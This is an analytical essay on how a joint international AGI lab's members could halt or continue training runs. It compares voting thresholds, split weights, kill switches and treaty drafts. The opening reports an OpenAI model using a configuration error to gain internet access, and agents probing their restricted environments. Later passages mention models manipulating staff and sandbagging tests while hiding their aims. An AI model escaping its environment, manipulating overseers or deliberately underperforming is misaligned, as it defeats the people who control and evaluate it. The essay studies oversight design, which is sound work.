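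Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because one of them had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the company's second pause in three months. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Google introduced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, the same day.

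On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights from theft and to make the model behave as intended. Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the system. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

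Google was still releasing new models during Anthropic's delay. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu, 2026). According to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. The release does not show how much training Google did during the delay.

Anthropic had not stopped its other work either. It released two new models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The post also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check when pretraining was due to begin or when it does begin. It accepts that the company probably did move the date, because Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

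Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. In the forecasting model that Lifland (2026) uses in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, this delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Lifland expects more from another Anthropic commitment, which is to wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept doing it as AI progress accelerated. The scope of a halt right therefore also matters. If a member of a joint lab can stop a training run but not the research that makes the next one more powerful, its halt may achieve little even if nobody else continues the halted run.

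OpenAI's pause was useful on its own because the danger came from OpenAI's systems, and the company could fix them whatever its rivals did. A pause by one company does much less to reduce dangers that come from the whole industry. According to Fudan University's summary of one proposal for a joint pause, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making AI much safer overall.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its most powerful models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Anthropic pointed out that the vulnerability that prompted the order could already be reproduced in rival systems.

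### A halt without every country

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence could work even if some countries refused to join, provided its members controlled the supply of advanced AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' smallest features, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the memory the chips need.

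A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to everyone else. Its members would have to move their chips into large clusters that inspectors could monitor, which would also prevent outsiders from renting those chips remotely. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

The coalition would also forbid its citizens to help with banned research anywhere in the world. Countries that joined could use its computers for safe and beneficial projects, while those that stayed out would face trade restrictions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would first impose sanctions, then use cyber operations, and finally seize or disable the hardware.

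Enhanced cooperation binds only the participating states, but a coalition to halt training would try to control what outsiders do, because a single reckless project could defeat its purpose. It would therefore need far more power over outsiders than any enhanced cooperation has.

The MIRI researchers admit that the plan has weaknesses. Researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous system. Monitoring would be expensive, especially for small countries and in the early years, when few members would share the cost.

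The Australian Institute of International Affairs article casts more doubt on controlling AI through chips. It notes that within a year of Washington restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making Huawei phone chips that the controls were meant to block. This is good evidence against trying to hold China back from outside, but weaker evidence against an agreement that China has joined, since few other countries could build their own chip industry.

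The article's other objection applies to any agreement between the United States and China. Neither would accept a freeze it could not check, and AI models are much harder to inspect than nuclear facilities. The MIRI plan would have inspectors check chips instead. Barnett and Scher, who work on the same team, note that training advanced AI requires many chips and that large numbers of chips are detectable, though they warn that this could change.

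Barnett and Scher also see some value in halting alone. They suggest that the United States could pause first and use its lead to negotiate with China. Pausing would be a sacrifice, so it would show that the United States took the danger seriously. They do not expect the pause to last without an agreement, because other countries would eventually catch up. Lifland recommends a similar approach. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

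A member could send the same kind of signal by leaving a joint AI lab, and the signal would be stronger if the member gave up a lot by leaving. A country important to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, could also refuse to supply the lab with new equipment. But that would take effect slowly and would not stop a training run on chips the lab already had.

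## Who could continue in practice: votes, data centres, model weights and clauses

Members that want to finish a training run after another member has called a halt need a rule that allows it, chips, the partly trained model and people who know how to work on it. A founding treaty can leave all of these with the members that continue, or it can make those members depend on the one that objected.

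### How many members must refuse

The simplest continuation clause just sets a number. If a lab has n members and any c of them may carry on together, a halt stops the work only when fewer than c are left. That takes

n − c + 1

refusals, which is the effective halt threshold. For a lab with nine members, the formula gives these results:

| Members needed to continue | Refusals needed to stop the work |
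|---|---|
| 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 |

The formula does not depend on how many members have a formal right to call a halt. A treaty could give each of the nine governments that right, but if any six may continue, three governments calling a halt together still cannot stop the run. By the same formula, 19 of the EU's 27 states would have to refuse to join in order to prevent a group of nine from going ahead on the accelerated route.

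The formula treats members as interchangeable, but governments are not. If one of them owns all the chips, the other eight cannot continue without it, whatever the treaty permits. Continuing also requires several things at once, each with its own threshold. Suppose it takes five of the nine members' votes to continue and six of their nine keys to unlock the model. Defeating the vote takes five refusals, but keeping the model locked takes only four, so four governments can stop the work. They lose that power if the others have a way around the lock, such as their own copy of the model weights.

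### A draft treaty with nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is detailed enough to test these numbers on. Forethought is a research organisation, and by AGI (artificial general intelligence) it means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It calls its proposed lab "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The note is work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Its gaps show which questions a real treaty would have to answer.

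The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and a matching share of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15% of the equity. Forethought reserves 10% for countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves, and 23% for later investors. Companies could invest but would have no vote.

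Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and, according to the main text, the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty in the appendix omits this second condition.

The list of major decisions includes which company does the work, what limits apply to the values trained into the system, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Starting or stopping a training run is not on the list. The lab would have to follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety rules for increasingly capable systems, which the members would adopt by a two-thirds vote. If that policy specified when training must stop, the smaller founders would have some protection. Otherwise a training run looks like an ordinary decision, and the United States could start, halt and restart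 it alone, even if the other eight all voted against it.

This gap is odd, because Forethought wants an international project partly so that its developers can slow down, and thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. But the draft gives that ability to the lab as a whole, and the largest member decides the lab's ordinary votes.

The smaller founders have more power over deployment, which any four founders could refuse. But it is unclear whether "deployment" includes using a model inside the lab. If it does not, four founders could keep a system off the market while the lab used it to build a more powerful one.

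Their power over deployment also depends on the condition missing from the appendix. Without it, only vote shares count. The nine founders together hold 67% of the equity, just above the two thirds required, so before anyone else had votes, the United States would need the support of almost every other founder. Once other countries had invested, it could get the roughly 15 points it lacked from them instead. If the lab counted only the founders' shares at the start, the United States would have 78% of the votes and could reach two thirds alone.

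### Six keys out of nine

The draft also gives founders power over the weights. If technically feasible, the lab would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that nobody could use the weights unless six founders agreed. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method in which any six of the nine parts reveal a secret but any five reveal nothing.

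The votes and the keys can give different answers to the same halt:

| Founders that want to stop | Can they win an ordinary vote to stop? | Can the others unlock the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| One, other than the United States | No | Yes, eight remain |
| Three, without the United States | No | Yes, exactly six remain |
| Four, without the United States | No | No, only five remain |
| The United States alone | Yes | Yes, eight remain |

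Three founders would therefore lose the vote and be unable to keep the model locked. Four would also lose the vote, but they could keep the model locked. If the United States called a halt, the other eight would have enough keys and about half of the computing power, so they could probably carry on if they were willing to break the rules.

These conclusions go beyond Forethought's proposal, which uses the split to stop the United States from taking control of the data centres once AGI exists and does not discuss how the lock would work in a safety halt. Encryption protects a stored model, but during training the chips have to work with the unlocked weights, so founders who withdrew their consent halfway through would be too late unless the system required it again. A model trained from scratch has no earlier weights to unlock. Four founders would therefore have the most power between stages,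 for example when the lab wanted to refine a model it had already trained. To give them more, the treaty would have to require six fresh approvals at every stage, including the first.

### Kill switches and who may use them

The lab's computing power would be half in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches, again as a guard against an American takeover. A switch could enforce a safety halt too, but the proposal leaves several points open:

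- whether one leader could use a switch alone;
- whether it would shut down every data centre or only some;
- whether it would pause the chips or destroy them;
- whether fear of an accident would be a valid reason to use it, or only a breach of the treaty;
- who could allow the chips to run again.

If any leader could shut down everything, the threshold for a halt would in effect be one leader, and the American majority would matter little. If six leaders had to agree, a switch would give a lone objector no extra power.

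Forethought doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. It mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. One small founder could then do little more than slow a run down. If all eight destroyed their chips halfway through a 100-day run, and those chips were half of the total, the United States would need another 100 days to finish instead of 50. Forethought wants the lab's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so the remaining half of the chips would still provide 1.5 to five times the computing power of a run without the joint lab.

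Destroying expensive chips is also a drastic step for a government that wants more tests. If it saw a 5% risk of disaster, it might hesitate until it was too late, and the other governments would know this. A switch that paused the chips for a few weeks would be easier to use and therefore a more believable threat.

Good security could interfere with any remote off switch. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the US government alone and expects its data centres to have no connection to outside networks, so even the president would have to order a designated person on the project to switch them off. If a joint lab also isolated its data centres, each founder would need a trusted official on site to shut them down.

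Founders might also train a model outside the lab. Under Forethought's draft, members need the lab's approval for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) and must accept checks that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. Approving such a run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could probably approve its own. Enforcing the agreement is a major decision and takes two thirds of the votes. The other members would have at most 48%, so they could not pass measures against the United States on their own. They would have to rely on the split weights and the kill switches, or on withholding supplies for new chips.

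### Stopping unless enough members agree to go on

A treaty can give a minority more power by changing which decision needs a vote. If nine governments decide by majority whether to stop a run, five must vote to stop it, but if each new stage needs six votes to begin, four can stop the run by withholding theirs. The governments that want to continue then have to show that the next stage is safe, and the four don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

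Hastings-Woodhouse builds her project partly on this principle. Before each of several checkpoints, the technical teams would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. A supermajority of the project's Board would then have to approve the next step. Checkpoints could come before and after the first stage of training, before the project uses the model internally, and whenever the model gets access to more systems or data. If each founder had one seat on such a Board, four founders who had no say over internal use in Forethought's lab would have a say here.

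Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an emergency stop for dangers that appear between checkpoints. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once through a designated contact, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Those who called the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the Board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the Board would have the final say on whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

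She recognises that someone might use the stop for sabotage, and suggests that staff could instead file urgent requests for a pause if that risk seemed greater. A joint lab would have more reason to worry, because a government that had lost a vote could tell one of its citizens on the staff to stop the run anyway. Without senior approval, such a halt would last only about an hour, but a Board of government representatives might then split along national lines.

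Requiring safety cases also has a drawback. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks watertight ones for very advanced models may be impossible by the time a lab can train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Members that joined mainly for the benefits of AI would find this hard to accept. They would press for a lower standard of proof, and could call any checkpoint the lab failed to pass a veto in disguise.

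### Chips that need permission to keep running

Staff and officials can stop a run only while they have access to the machines. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on a proposed technology, discusses AI chips that enforce rules themselves. Each would contain a second processor that checks what the chip may do. Every member of a group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would have to sign any change to the rules.

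The rules would also expire, for instance after three months. A majority of the approvers could extend them if the group failed to agree on new ones. Without an extension, the chips would lock or, in a later version of the technology, fall back on a more restrictive basic set of rules.

Refusing to extend the rules can thus halt the chips, so the formula applies. If an extension needs signatures from two of the three approvers, two refusals stop the chips. If it needs only one signature, all three must refuse. If it needs all three, any one approver can stop every chip in the system, including those of the other two.

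But a refusal takes effect only at the next expiry date. If the approvers have just extended the rules for three months, a run that needs 80 days will finish anyway. Shorter periods would allow a quicker halt but also give each approver more chances to demand something in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie worry about this kind of blackmail, so they suggest extending the rules by majority vote. They also say that some blocking power could help a group press for more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

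The fallback rules could make a halt less disruptive. They might allow most everyday uses of AI while blocking research on more powerful systems, so a dispute over one training run would not shut down services people already depend on. Aarne and Petrie think states would more readily accept having no veto over new rules if they could resort to the fallback when they disliked one. But they expect the fallback to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept being kept out of advanced research indefinitely.

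### When a veto protects the run

Requiring every approver to sign new rules can work against caution. Aarne and Petrie point out that the government most willing to take risks can then block any rules stricter than it will accept.

The MIRI researchers' draft treaty, whose withdrawal rules came up earlier, has a similar problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either inspector could prevent a run from starting.

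After the start, the treaty's technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities, and would decide when training could resume. But each member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions. On a literal reading, the country doing the training could veto the order to pause. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also tighten the limits on training at once, but those changes would end after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep them.

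The agreement that Scher and colleagues require also prevents one country from loosening the limits. The drafters could keep that advantage and still protect the pause by letting either the United States or China veto a restart, but letting neither veto a halt. Other countries would have no veto in either case, even if they feared a run just as much.

The researchers list stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chip clusters. New chips could need continuing approval from several countries, much as in Aarne and Petrie's plan, so that a country that left the treaty could no longer use them. The countries could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if an owner withdrew.

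### Labs with fewer places to go

Members have less to gain from leaving if nobody may train advanced AI elsewhere. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single lab with a worldwide monopoly on such training. Its members would ban all other training above a set amount of computing power and require cloud companies to block it. If the lab could not prove its systems safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs.

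The lab's scientists would also promise not to work on similar projects after leaving, because keys and switches cannot control what they remember. If a halt came after they had trained most of a model, a government that hired them could catch up faster than one that started from nothing.

Hausenloy and colleagues want the lab in a neutral place and mention Singapore. If all the machines were there, neither the United States nor China could finish a run by keeping control of data centres on its own soil, although the host would gain power over both. The plan depends on the ban working everywhere, and they do not address whether that is politically feasible.

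A lab of medium-sized countries would be in a very different position, because few of its members could continue alone. One or two large contributors might therefore be able to stop a run by withdrawing. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their chips, talent and data to build competitive models. But the United States and China, with about 90% of the capacity between them, would be outside the lab and free to continue.

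In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) consider how a joint lab should identify and respond to threats to global security. They take biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs, as a model for governing it. This comparison supports treating an emergency halt as a safety procedure for the staff to carry out, as Hastings-Woodhouse does, and leaving governments to decide whether to restart.

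### Five continuation clauses

The founders of a joint lab could choose among at least five rules for what happens after a halt. The comparison with EU rules is an analogy that none of these proposals makes.

| When the others may continue | What a halt achieves | Main weakness | Similar EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, unless every member agrees | The run stays stopped | One member can block the lab for good or demand a price | Unanimity |
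| After a fixed delay | A known amount of time for tests and persuasion | The others can simply wait | The accelerated route, with its four months of talks |
| With a supermajority of all members and an outside finding that the run is safe | The run stays stopped unless both conditions are met | Members may fight over who appoints the experts, and the experts may be wrong | Authorisation, which needs a vote of all states, a Commission proposal and normally the Parliament's consent |
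| Only without the shared weights and data centres | Those who continue must use their own | It hardly affects a member with enough chips and a copy of the weights | The rule that participating states pay for their own cooperation unless all agree to share the cost |
| Only if they lose the lab's licence to train | Further training becomes illegal, and they may lose chip supplies | Someone has to enforce this against a powerful government | Exclusive competence, where states have given up the power to act alone |

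Governments have accepted unanimity in a large technical project before. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the nuclear fusion project ITER gives the EU 45% of the votes and another member 10%, but requires unanimity on many issues. ITER's members, who include the United States, China and Russia, have much less reason to fear that a rival will finish first than the members of an AI lab would.

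Intelsat had a rule that made some decisions easier to pass after a delay. Under its first agreements in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members (MacAskill and Hadshar 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, the European members could delay such a decision for 60 days but not block it. Forethought's draft borrows Intelsat's weighted votes but not this rule.

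A fixed delay suits problems that researchers can find and fix in that time. It helps much less when nobody knows how to make the system safe, because the danger will be the same when the delay ends. The lab could base the length of the delay on how long its tests usually take, and allow an extension if they revealed something new.

The third clause lets a lone member win with evidence instead of votes. If six of nine governments and an outside panel must all approve a restart, either four governments or the panel can keep the run stopped. The panel will approve many more runs if it is asked whether there is proof of danger than if it is asked whether there is good evidence of safety. Tests can also mislead, because a model may recognise when people are testing it and deliberately do badly or hide its aims, as Hastings-Woodhouse warns.

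Taking away the shared weights and data centres works best if no member has enough of its own to continue. Losing them would be a serious obstacle in a lab of medium-sized countries, but a minor one for the United States in the lab Forethought describes, where it would have half the chips on its territory. The clause also has to apply before a dispute begins, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the weights afterwards. For a halt to work, a lab's members would need to share something as hard to replace as the budget guarantee that let Hungary hold up the first Ukraine loan.

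A licence requirement is only as effective as the penalty for training without a licence. Under Forethought's draft, countries that train without permission lose access to AI-related trade, which could hurt a small state badly. But enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it. A treaty could avoid this by barring a member accused of a violation from voting on it, although a government powerful enough to block enforcement might refuse to sign.

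The clauses can also work together. For example, any one of nine members could stop a run for 60 days, with the weights locked during that time. The others would then need six votes and an outside safety finding to restart, and anyone who trained elsewhere in the meantime would lose the licence and the chip supplies that come with it. A false alarm would delay the lab by two months, and a government with a valid objection would have that time to convince either the outside experts or three other governments.
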